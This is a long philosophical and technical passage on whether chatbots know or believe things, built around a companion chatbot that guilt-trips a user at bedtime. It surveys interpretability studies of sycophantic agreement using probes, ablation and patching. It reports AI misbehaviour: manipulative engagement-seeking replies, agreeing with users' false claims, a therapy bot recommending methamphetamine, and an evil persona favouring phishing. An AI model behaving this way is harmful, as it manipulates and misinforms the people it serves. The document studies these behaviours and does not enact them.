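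In the goodnight example, an interpretationist has no reason to attribute beliefs to the two-choice program, since its two scores predict everything it does and are just as easy to use. A real companion chatbot is harder to predict, and it may help to assume that it wants the user to stay and believes that guilt will keep her. An interpretationist should add the further belief that this hurts her only if doing so improves the predictions. It would if, for instance, the chatbot softened its plea whenever the user mentioned an early shift or a bad week. From one guilt reply alone, an interpretationist should conclude that the chatbot may have a belief about what keeps her, but not yet that it has one about what harms her.

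The answer also depends on which desires we attribute to the system. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to ChatGPT. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains their proposal that a chatbot in a given conversation wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals its instructions give it. If a companion wants to avoid harm, its guilt reply is evidence that it did not believe the reply was harmful. If it wants above all to keep the chat going, the same reply is compatible with a belief that the user will suffer. We cannot tell from the reply alone which pair of belief and desire is right.

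### Sixteen questions about the same case

An advantage of interpretationism is that researchers can test its predictions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested them on 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each case posed a yes-or-no question with an unknown answer, such as whether the patient had the disease.

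For every case, the researchers asked the model 16 questions. Three were different ways of asking how likely a yes was. The other 13 required a decision, such as whether to test the patient, and most included instructions about the stakes. In one, the researchers told the model to act if the probability was above 33%. In another, they told it to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and in a third they offered it a bet that would win two points or lose one. Anyone who only weighs expected gains and losses should switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three.

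If the model has a degree of belief about a patient, a single number should lie behind all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number z, which runs from 0 to 1, and they assume that the chance of a yes decision rises with it:

logit P(yes to question j) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Here α_j and β_j together set the point at which the model tends to switch its answer to question j from no to yes, and β_j sets how sharply it switches. If α_j were 1.4 and β_j were 2, a model with a z of 0.5 would order the test about 80% of the time, and one with a z of 0.2 about 20%. Both constants are the same for every patient, so z has to account for all the differences between patients.

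The researchers inferred z from a model's answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance measures how often predictions put cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Weaker models scored much lower, and the wording of a decision affected them more. For example, they often needed a higher probability to say yes when the decision was presented as a bet. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions. Asking the best models for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive performance.

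These results are good evidence that attributing degrees of belief to capable models helps predict their behaviour, at least for one-off judgments. They don't show that the beliefs are true, because concordance here compares a model's answers with one another, and a model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease could also score well. Smolin and Wilder also leave open whether a real belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

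The results provide less evidence about harm to users. In all three domains, the researchers directed the model's attention to the unknown fact and asked it to judge or decide, but nobody asks a companion chatbot to estimate the chance that its next message will keep the user awake. There was also no case in which the model's own reply could hurt the person it was talking to.

Researchers could adapt the test by collecting 500 farewells, asking a model 16 questions about whether a guilt-inducing reply would hurt each user, and inferring z from the answers. They could then check whether z predicts what the model sends when it plays the companion and nobody mentions harm. If it does, an interpretationist would have good grounds to say that a belief about harm affects the model's replies to farewells. If z predicts the answers to the questions but not those replies, the model would have a belief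 about the harm that makes no visible difference to how it treats the user.

### Representationalism

Representationalists think a system has a belief only if it has an internal representation that plays the right role. Predicting its behaviour is therefore not enough to show that it has one. For example, two companion chatbots might both avoid guilt-inducing replies, one because it represents the harm and the other because a filter deletes any message containing "on my own". They could behave identically for months, yet it seems wrong to say that both believe something about the user's feelings.

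Researchers can look for such a representation in language models. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on these models. For example, economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care. However, researchers can read and alter every number inside the model.

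Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. The model saw only lists of moves, never the rules or a board. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to guess whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When Li and colleagues altered the model's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to fit the altered position, so the model was using that representation to choose moves. From this and similar work, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world. They leave open whether these representations guide action steadily enough to count as beliefs.

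Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like representation, which is something like an internal tag that marks a claim as true or false. In the goodnight example, the claim is "this reply will hurt her".

| Condition | What it requires | In the goodnight example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tag is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It marks the claim as true for clearly hurtful replies and false for clearly harmless ones |
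| Coherence | The tag respects logic and rephrasing | "This reply will hurt her" and "she will be hurt by this reply" get the same mark, and "this reply won't hurt her" gets the opposite one |
| Uniformity | The same tag works across subjects | The tag that marks claims about her feelings also marks claims about cities and numbers |
| Use | The tag helps to determine what the model writes | Changing the mark changes how likely the guilt reply is |

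All four come in degrees, and none is enough alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that told true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. A probe for harm could fail in the same way by detecting messages that people complain about online. Such messages are often hurtful, but a message that nobody complains about may also hurt a lonely user.

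Information can meet the condition of use even if a stronger tendency outweighs it. But the same information may affect one reply and not another. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot used information about harm when it condemned recommending substance use, but it may not have used that information when it recommended methamphetamine.

A representationalist would therefore refuse to judge the goodnight example using the transcript. If "this reply will hurt her" has a tag that meets all four conditions, the chatbot believes it. If the claim is also true, and the chatbot didn't arrive at it by luck, there is a good case that the chatbot knows this.

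Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that even a representation that meets the four conditions may not be a belief. People can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it. A lawyer may accept her client's innocence during the trial and plan everything around it while privately doubting it. Her acceptance guides what she does and is fairly coherent, so these features do not distinguish it from belief. Friedman and Duede propose varying the circumstances to tell the two apart, because beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance can shift with the stakes.

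A companion chatbot might accept both "I've waited for you all day" and "she'll be glad she stayed" because its role requires it. To find out whether it believes either claim, researchers would have to observe how it behaves outside the role as well as examine its activations, so representationalists also need behavioural tests.

### Taking ordinary talk literally

Cappelen and Dever think we already have enough evidence. In their view, ChatGPT literally understands and answers questions, such as what the capital of France is. They argue that a system that answers questions and makes suggestions must also have other mental capacities, including beliefs and desires, and they conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They also deny that researchers can discover its mental states by examining its internal mechanisms. Here they disagree with Herrmann and Levinstein.

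Cappelen and Dever's case is strongest against quick dismissals. Many sceptics say that a chatbot is "just" autocomplete, but Cappelen and Dever reply that being made of pigments in oil doesn't make a van Gogh just pigments in oil. Sceptics also point to a chatbot's bizarre mistakes, but children give irrelevant answers and make things up too, and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

Exposing a bad argument against AI knowledge doesn't show that AI systems know things. Cappelen and Dever's positive case rests on the observation that the chatbot understood and answered. A sceptic will say that this description assumes what they want to prove, and that we observe only text that answers the question. A recorded museum guide also gives correct facts about the paintings, and it understands nothing. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a recording cannot answer a question nobody foresaw. That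 is a good reply, but it relies on how flexibly the system behaves, so their original observation was not enough.

Someone who takes ordinary talk literally can easily grant that the companion chatbot has general knowledge of the harm, because it gives a sensible answer when asked. The guilt reply is less clear. Some readers would say that the chatbot knew exactly what it was doing, and others that it was only playing its part. Simple observation works best when observers agree, so it is less useful here.

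### Reasons to deny that chatbots know anything

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, is more sceptical. He argued in a 2022 paper that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences of words. If we ask it who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to follow that question in human writing. On his view, the guilt reply in the goodnight example is just the kind of text that tends to follow a farewell to a clingy companion.

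This description is accurate, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that Shanahan's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Knowing what a system is rewarded for in training doesn't tell us how it earns the reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for having offspring, yet people form accurate beliefs about many things, partly because such beliefs helped our ancestors have offspring. Similarly, a model may be better at predicting what comes next in a conversation about a quarrel if it represents who is hurt. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does this.

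In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than Shanahan. They argue that when someone says a bat is stuck in the window, only her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Even a word with a single meaning has that meaning only because speakers intend to follow the conventions of a language. A language model trains on numbered pieces of text, so at most it has beliefs about which pieces tend to follow which. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, "I suppose I'll just sit here on my own" means nothing when a chatbot produces it, and the chatbot has no beliefs about a user to act on.

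Part of their case rests on the claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning is intended. That is true only at the start because, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates a word's vector with information from the words before it. By the later layers, "bat" can have quite different vectors after "cricket" and after "cave".

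Other philosophers respond that a word can refer to something because of the word's history in a community, even if the speaker knows nothing about the thing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the speaker must still intend to follow that history. In an example they take from Saul Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Whether language models have even this minimal intention is unsettled. But the user understands the sentence and feels guilty, so the reply can hurt her even if, strictly speaking, it means nothing.

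DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, denies that language models have knowledge, on different grounds. Raters tend to prefer fluent, confident answers, so training on their preferences rewards a model for seeming sincere whether or not it is right. In one exchange, a model without access to a clock gave the exact time in Tokyo, then apologised when the user questioned it. DeVilling compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for its truth. DeVilling holds that language models have no beliefs, but that we should still judge their outputs as claims to knowledge by asking whether the system had adequate grounds for them.

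This fits one part of the goodnight example well. "I've waited for you all day" is false, since the program did nothing between chats, and a reward for keeping the user would favour it anyway. But Frankfurt's bullshitter may know the truth and not care about it. Likewise, an engagement reward that ignores the user's distress can produce a system that represents her distress and still sends the reply. DeVilling's argument supports the claim that training does little to make a model act on the truth more strongly than the claim that the model has no information about it.

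### Does knowledge need consciousness?

Some philosophers would deny that a chatbot knows anything unless it is conscious. John Searle argued that a state can be a genuine belief only if it could, in principle, become conscious. The ink in a medical handbook is about penicillin only because people read it that way. Searle would say that a thought can be about penicillin for the thinker only if the thinker is capable of conscious thought. The argument seems especially strong for knowledge of harm, because a system that has never felt anything might have learned how people use the word "hurt" without grasping what is bad about being hurt.

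People know their phone numbers while they are asleep, and Searle can accommodate this because the knowledge can become conscious when they wake. Knowledge of experiences one has never had is harder for him to explain. A doctor who has never had a migraine can know that a certain drug causes them and that patients dread them. Searle's defenders may answer that she has at least had other pains, but to avoid prescribing the drug she needs information about its effects, which she could have without ever having felt any pain. Lederman and Mahowald add that, for an interpretationist, spiders and fish can have beliefs whether or not they are conscious.

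If knowledge requires consciousness and the companion chatbot is not conscious, it did not know that the guilt reply would hurt the user. It could still have accurately predicted her distress and used that prediction to choose its words. A developer trying to stop the guilt replies would need to find out whether it did, even if such a prediction doesn't count as knowledge.

### Which entity would be the knower?

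"The chatbot" can refer to several things, which may not all know the same facts. It might mean the trained network, which talks to millions of people at once. It could also mean the network as it runs in one conversation, the character it plays there, or the whole product, including its memory of the user.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires. As Beckmann and Butlin report, he rejects the view that the quasi-agent is the trained network, because the network is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation and behaves too differently in different settings. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one part of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle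 many users at once. Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of runs that each take over the memory of the same conversation. The thread continues even if the company switches to a different model partway through.

Beckmann and Butlin favour a narrower candidate, one model running in one conversation. As a model reads and writes, it stores information about each piece of text, and its later steps draw on that information. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with eight channels for carrying this information forward, so after 100 pieces of text, the next step draws on 80 × 8 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier steps. The stored information can include things the model has not yet written. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", activity for "rabbit" appeared before Claude began writing the line, which ended with that word.

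A different model taking over the conversation would receive the words but not this store. Suppose a companion app switches models just after the user says goodnight, and the old model had represented that she was upset without writing it down. The new model would have to work this out from the transcript, and might fail to. On Chalmers's view, the same quasi-agent would have lost a quasi-belief, whereas on Beckmann and Butlin's view, one possible knower would have been replaced by another.

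The character is a more surprising candidate. Keeling and Street (2026) describe "illusionists", such as Jonathan Birch, who hold that the characters in these conversations are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states. Beckmann and Butlin take characters more seriously if they are stable enough to recognise from one occasion to the next, such as the helpful assistant or a character that claims to be conscious. In a small experiment, they used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted the second character. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a ghost in the machine every time. They then shifted the stored information from its earlier messages towards the assistant, without changing the transcript, and it called itself a language model all ten times.

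A character may also have its own preferences. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Oscar Gilg and colleagues, who found internal activity that tracks which tasks a model prefers. When the model played its usual assistant character, this activity was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it became strong for phishing when the model played an evil character. If the companion character is the knower, the assistant's statements about guilt trips are not evidence of what the companion knows.

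The whole product may contain information that the network lacks. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with memory loss can know a museum's address because it is in the notebook he always carries and consults. By the same reasoning, a companion app could know that a user sleeps badly if its chatbot reads her file before every chat. If the sleep data are in a database that only the billing department opens, the case that the app knows is much weaker.

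These distinctions matter when a model's behaviour contradicts its answers. Suppose someone asks an assistant on Monday whether "I suppose I'll just sit here on my own" is a manipulative reply to a user saying goodnight, and it answers yes. On Tuesday the same network, playing a companion, sends those words to a lonely user. Monday's answer is good evidence that the network's weights contain general knowledge of the harm. But the activations on Tuesday are different, and Tuesday's chat may not have triggered that knowledge.

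A model may reach different beliefs about the same case in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about each of a set of cases, then asked for probabilities. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning it had just produced.

A long conversation can also change what a model represents as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers inside Google's Gemma 3, then ran the model through a scripted conversation about AI consciousness. Its representation of general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same, but answers about its own consciousness that it had represented as false at the start were now represented as true. Text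 framed as a science fiction story had a much weaker effect.

A model that has spent weeks playing a companion who pines for the user might similarly come to represent "she is hurting me by leaving" as true and "I am manipulating her" as false. Nobody has tested this for guilt replies, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that models playing historical figures mostly kept their usual representations of what is true. A companion role might also leave those representations mostly unchanged, in which case the model could still contain the information that it is manipulating the user.

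To find out, an investigator needs evidence from Tuesday's conversation. Asking the companion "Was that manipulative?" may not provide it, because the question could activate information that played no part in Tuesday's reply.

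## Does a model register that a claim is false while agreeing with it?

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity during a single reply for evidence of what the model registered. They have done this most thoroughly for sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a neutral question correctly but endorses a wrong answer once the user has stated it. Suppose a user writes "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney. Am I correct?" and the model says yes, although it answers "Canberra" when asked only for the capital. The fact is evidently stored in its weights. While the model produced the "yes", its activity may have carried the information that the claim was false, but a stronger tendency to agree may have outweighed it. Or the user's opinion may have steered the processing so early that the model never retrieved the fact.

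### Probes, ablation and patching

As a model processes text, small components called attention heads update each word's vector, layer by layer, with information from earlier words. The model predicts its next word from the vector at the end of the prompt, so researchers mostly study the information that reaches that vector.

To build a probe for false claims, a researcher runs the model on many prompts in which the user is wrong and many in which the user is right, and records the final vector each time. The simplest method subtracts the average vector for right users from the average for wrong users. The difference is a direction, w, and the probe scores any new vector h as h · w. For example, if vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for wrong users and (1, 1) for right users, w would be (2, 0). A new prompt with the vector (2.8, 0.4) would score 5.6, which is closer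 to the wrong-user average's score of 6 than to the right-user average's score of 2, so the probe would mark the new claim as false.

A successful probe shows that someone can read the information from the model's activity, unless the probe has learned something else, as the truth probes that failed on negated sentences had. A sycophancy probe, for example, may detect only agreement. To guard against this, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes honest agreement with true claims among its examples of candid replies. These replies read exactly like sycophantic ones, so a probe that has learned only agreement misclassifies them.

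Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, so researchers also alter the model's activity and check whether its replies change. They can steer the model by adding a direction such as w to its activity, or ablate some of its heads, usually by setting their output to zero. If ablation changes the replies, those heads contributed to them. But as Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, ablation removes everything a head does, including functions unrelated to the question. A lack of change is also hard to interpret, because other heads may have the same function.

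Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the user states an opinion, and copies a piece of activity from one run into the other. Whatever the two runs share stays the same. Let d be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer. The share of the opinion's effect that the patch undoes is:

recovery = (d_patched − d_opinion) / (d_plain − d_opinion)

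If d is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it, and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, or one half. This shows that the patched activity carries part of the opinion's effect, but not what the activity represents, so researchers usually combine patching with probes.

### A signal that the user is wrong

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that models register the user's error and agree regardless. The study covers twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much the output differed between users who answered a trivia question wrongly and users who answered it correctly. Pandey then made the same comparison between false and true statements that the model had to judge in isolation, using different questions.

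Largely the same heads responded in both tasks. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the 15 that responded most strongly were the same in each task. About one would overlap by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. Pandey also trained a probe to distinguish users who were wrong from users who were right, then tested it on plain statements. In Gemma, the probe scored a false statement above a true one 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the smallest model, it did so only 61% of the time.

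Pandey then switched off the 13 shared heads in Gemma. The model agreed with 81% of users' false claims, up from 28%, while its accuracy at judging statements on their own barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads had evidently helped Gemma contradict users, but it could judge a statement without them. This is good evidence that information about falsehood affects how Gemma replies. Pandey uses "lying" to mean only a signal that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about conscious knowing or intent.

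The result is weaker evidence about the replies in which Gemma agrees. Switching off the heads had an effect in conversations where Gemma would otherwise have contradicted the user, which shows that the signal helps Gemma contradict users. "Registered and overruled" also requires the signal to be present when Gemma gives in. Pandey chose the heads from averages over all prompts with a wrong user, and Gemma contradicts most such users, so the average could be high even if the signal were faint or missing whenever Gemma gave in.

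The shared heads also do different things in different models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false claim in the test, and switching off its shared heads reduced its agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on true-or-false statements was 50% before and after, but guessing would score the same if half the statements were true, so this result can't show that any knowledge survived. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the output of the shared heads with their average output had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to other heads that do the same thing. Removing the whole "user is wrong" direction did raise agreement, by 10.5 points.

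Pandey compares two versions of that Llama model, from before and after Meta updated its later training. The share of false claims the model agreed with fell from 39% to 3.5%. But the two tasks still shared 51 of its 72 top heads, compared with 57 before, and removing the direction now raised agreement by 27 points. The later training seems to have changed what the model does about a user's error much more than whether it registers one. So when a model stops agreeing with false claims, developers can't conclude that it has learned anything new about what is true.

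### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues examined three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user named another option, so they analysed only conversations in which the model gave in.

The first method, called the logit lens, takes the model's final step, which turns a vector into scores for possible next words, and applies it to the vectors at earlier layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the four options scored about the same until layer 16. After that, the correct answer pulled ahead unless the user had stated an opinion, in which case the user's answer did. The correct answer never led at one layer and then fell behind at a later one.

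The logit lens detects only information that is ready to become a word, so Chen and colleagues added a comparison using patching. In one version of each question, the user stated a wrong opinion. In another, the user gave no opinion, but the researchers swapped the letters of two options, moving the correct answer from D to B, for example. The model should answer B in both cases, but for different reasons. Patching in activity from the original question began to undo the effect of the opinion at around layer 12, but began to undo the effect of the letter swap only at layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. So the opinion reaches the final vector several layers before the model has an answer and affects which answer it then retrieves, which is the "biased retrieval" account.

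In Llama, a few early heads carry the opinion. Patching the four most important ones reduced the share of questions on which the model followed the opinion from 100% to 13.5%. Switching off just one of these heads made the model answer up to 44% of the questions correctly, and lowered its accuracy on questions without an opinion by at most 6%. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

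These heads seem to carry something like a pointer to the option the user prefers. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". When Chen and colleagues copied these heads' output into an unrelated question, it did little to carry over the old answer. Copying from the later heads that retrieve answers had about five times the effect. Probes also showed that those later heads encode the correct answer when the user gives no opinion, but strongly encode the user's answer when the user gives one.

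*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits this account better than its title suggests. The researchers found that seven models of about 7 billion parameters agreed with a user's wrong answer 64% of the time on average, which they describe as an override of learned knowledge. But when they applied the logit lens to Llama, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer once the user had stated an opinion. They also reversed some of the sycophancy by patching, but in Llama they patched layer 32, the last one. Patching so close to the output shows that the opinion has taken effect by then, but reveals little about where the effect starts.

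### Could both accounts be right?

The two accounts conflict if they describe the same moment in the same kind of conversation. According to Pandey, the model's activity marks the claim about Sydney as false, but later processing still produces agreement. According to Chen and colleagues, the opinion redirects the model before it retrieves an answer, so there may be no correct answer to override.

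But knowing that "Sydney" is wrong is different from knowing that the capital is Canberra. People often recognise a wrong answer without being able to recall the right one, and a model might do the same. To answer Pandey's question, "Am I correct?", the model has to judge a claim. In Chen and colleagues' task it chooses among four options, which it can do by following the pointer without judging the claim. A model could easily register falsehood in the first task and retrieve a biased answer in the second. Chen and colleagues comment that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness, since Pandey found them by contrasting correct and incorrect opinions. If so, the two studies found different components, and neither refutes the other.

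Both mechanisms may exist in one model. Chen and colleagues found that a largely different set of heads caused the model to change its answer when the user only said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without naming an alternative. Several of these heads strongly encoded the correct answer, and patching suggested that they pushed the output away from it. This looks much more like a model that represents the correct answer and suppresses it.

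But the heads might encode only the model's previous answer, which would be a simpler explanation. The model had just given the correct answer in every one of these conversations, so its previous answer and the correct answer were the same letter. Researchers could separate the two by including conversations that begin with a wrong answer. If the heads then encoded the wrong answer before the model changed it, they would be tracking what the model had said, and the result would provide no evidence that the model registers the truth.

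An experiment could decide between these accounts in cases where the user states an opinion. Researchers would train a probe on plain true and false statements, then collect false claims that the model correctly identifies as false when no user opinion is given. They would present each claim as the user's belief and compare the probe's output when the model agrees with its output when the model disagrees. If the model registers the error but another process overrides it, the probe should classify the claim as false about as clearly in both cases. If the user's opinion biases what the model retrieves, the probe's signal that the claim is false should be weak or missing when the model agrees.

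Researchers should then switch off the attention heads that carry the user's opinion. On both accounts, the model should now correct the user. On the overruling account, the internal mark that the claim is false was already present, so it should hardly change. On the biased retrieval account, the mark should appear or grow much stronger, because the opinion had been keeping it from forming. Researchers could also strengthen the mark without changing the opinion heads. If this alone made the model correct the user, the mark would help determine the reply. Neither Pandey nor Chen and colleagues report this combined test.

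### Treating the user's word as evidence

Both accounts assume that the user's opinion pushes the model away from the truth. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) suggests that the model may instead be treating the opinion as evidence and giving it too much weight. On this view, sycophantic agreement is an error in the same process that models need for revising their answers when a user supplies a document or corrects an outdated fact.

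They tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions, adding a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models followed such claims from other sources as well as from users, and did so far more often when the source seemed credible. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Opus 5 only 21%, but Opus 5 was also much less likely to accept the same suggestion from a source described as trustworthy (27%, against 98% for Sonnet 5). Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct.

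A model that agrees to please the user should agree less when the user can't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false belief had a similar effect on the answers in both cases. This is evidence against the models tailoring their agreement to an audience, but it doesn't rule out a learned tendency to agree that persists when there is nobody to please. The researchers also told the models in both cases that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any attempt to please.

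Evidence from the weights of two smaller models supports the link with updating. Shapira and colleagues identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic agreement, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they were also less influenced by experts, reference works and tools, even when these were right. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were among the original 1,000.

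A model that has accepted the user's claim is no longer acting against information it has, so it isn't knowingly agreeing with something false. It resembles someone who knew that Australia's capital was Canberra until a confident friend talked her out of it. When she now names the wrong city, she is mistaken but believes what she says.

Some sycophantic agreement cannot be a response to evidence, however. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave the small model Gemma-2-2b a hint from a user who professed to know nothing about the topic and to be "almost certainly wrong". The model still chose the option the user named on 71% of questions, compared with 14% without the hint. A model weighing evidence would not favour an option because of such a hint. Sharply reducing the model's attention to ordinary hints removed 75% of the harm from wrong ones and 76% of the benefit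 from right ones, so the mechanism passes on the named option whether or not it is correct.

Gupta and colleagues also raise doubts about how much of this behaviour comes from training for approval. The heads involved were already present in models trained only to predict text. Further training on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, which contained no hints, made one such model give in to hints in a chat. In two model families, the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that can be checked automatically, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. The tendency can therefore grow without a reward for pleasing anyone, so some sycophantic agreement may not be engagement-seeking behaviour. Chen and colleagues also found that most of Llama's opinion heads were present before assistant training, though the strongest had more than twice as much effect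 afterwards.

### Several behaviours under one name

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise such as "You are brilliant". In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement in the model's activations were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, and a probe could tell the two apart almost perfectly. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

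So a model can produce the same words of agreement from different internal states, depending on whether the claim is true. That seems to support Pandey, but the sycophantic replies here came from a constructed dataset. Without intervention, the model almost never agreed with the false claims, because Vennemeyer and colleagues had kept only facts it clearly knew. The probe therefore shows that the model's activity marks false agreement in text it reads from someone else. It may not do so when the model itself agrees with a false claim.

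In their steering experiments, adding the direction for false agreement changed how often Qwen3-30B agreed falsely by 17 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the other behaviours by about one point. A developer could therefore suppress false agreement and leave flattery nearly unchanged.

False agreement may come in more than one form. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared models that abandon a correct fact under pressure with models that abandon a neutral position and endorse the user's opinion. They trained a probe on each kind and tested it on both. The table shows the probability that a probe scores a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one. Guessing would give 0.50.

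| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, a probe for either factual or opinion sycophancy works well on the other kind, and the steering results were consistent with this. In Llama, a probe for factual sycophancy is not much better than guessing on opinions. Baez and colleagues caution that the examples may still differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, which would distort both probes. If the difference between the models is real, a developer can't assume that a finding about one model applies to another, even one of similar size.

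Pandey found that agreeing with opinions involves many of the same attention heads as agreeing with false facts, but that these heads write unrelated information in each case. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) likewise reports that three kinds of sycophancy share most of their heads. The most compactly represented kind had no head specific to it. An easily read signal can therefore come from processing spread across much of the model, so finding the signal doesn't show which part of the model produces the agreement.

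### From a false claim to a harmful reply

To count as a belief-like representation, a signal that separates true from false claims must also meet the other conditions, including coherence and use. Pandey's signal in Gemma-2-2B meets the use condition well, because switching it off changes the replies, and the accuracy condition reasonably well. Pandey did not test whether the signal is consistent under negation. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding heads push the model towards agreement, so "the signal that the user is wrong" may not describe what they do there.

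If the signal met those conditions and were present when the model gives in, the model would be agreeing despite having something close to knowledge that the user is wrong. The evidence makes this plausible for some small models in some conversations. It is at least as plausible that a stated opinion often prevents the relevant information from forming. In that case the fact is still in the model's weights but isn't available when it replies, much as a person can know a name but fail to recall it.

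Most experiments that looked inside models used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and short questions with one right answer. Results at 70 billion parameters look different. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between conversations in which the model resisted and those in which it gave in was largest in the middle layers and then shrank, which Pandey takes as a sign that later layers override earlier ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap grew until the last layer. Outside researchers can't examine the internals of the leading commercial models, so Shapira and colleagues' evidence about GPT-5.6 and Claude comes only from the models' answers. Those models were sensitive to how reliable a source seemed, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues tested agreed with self-described beginners about as often as with self-described experts. The comparison isn't exact, because Shapira and colleagues varied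 outside sources while Wang and colleagues varied what users said about themselves, but it is a reason not to assume that large models agree for the same reasons as small ones.

Registering that a claim is false is also different from registering that it is harmful. In the goodnight example, the chatbot's "I've waited for you all day" is false, and a probe for truth might well mark it so. That would not show that the chatbot had any information about the user's guilt or her lost sleep, since people say false things to each other at bedtime without hurting anyone. If the chatbot had written only "Already? Please don't go," it would have made no factual claim for the probe to mark, and the user might have stayed up just as late.

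## Does a model represent the user and what its reply will do to them?

To know that the guilt reply will hurt the user, a companion chatbot would need three things beyond a signal that a claim is false. It would need to represent her condition, for example that she is lonely and has slept badly for weeks, link the reply to a later effect, such as another hour awake, and represent that effect as bad for her. A system can do one of these without the others. A sleep tracker records that she is short of sleep but doesn't predict the effects of replies, and a program that predicts she will stay up chatting may represent this only as more engagement.

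### A picture of the user

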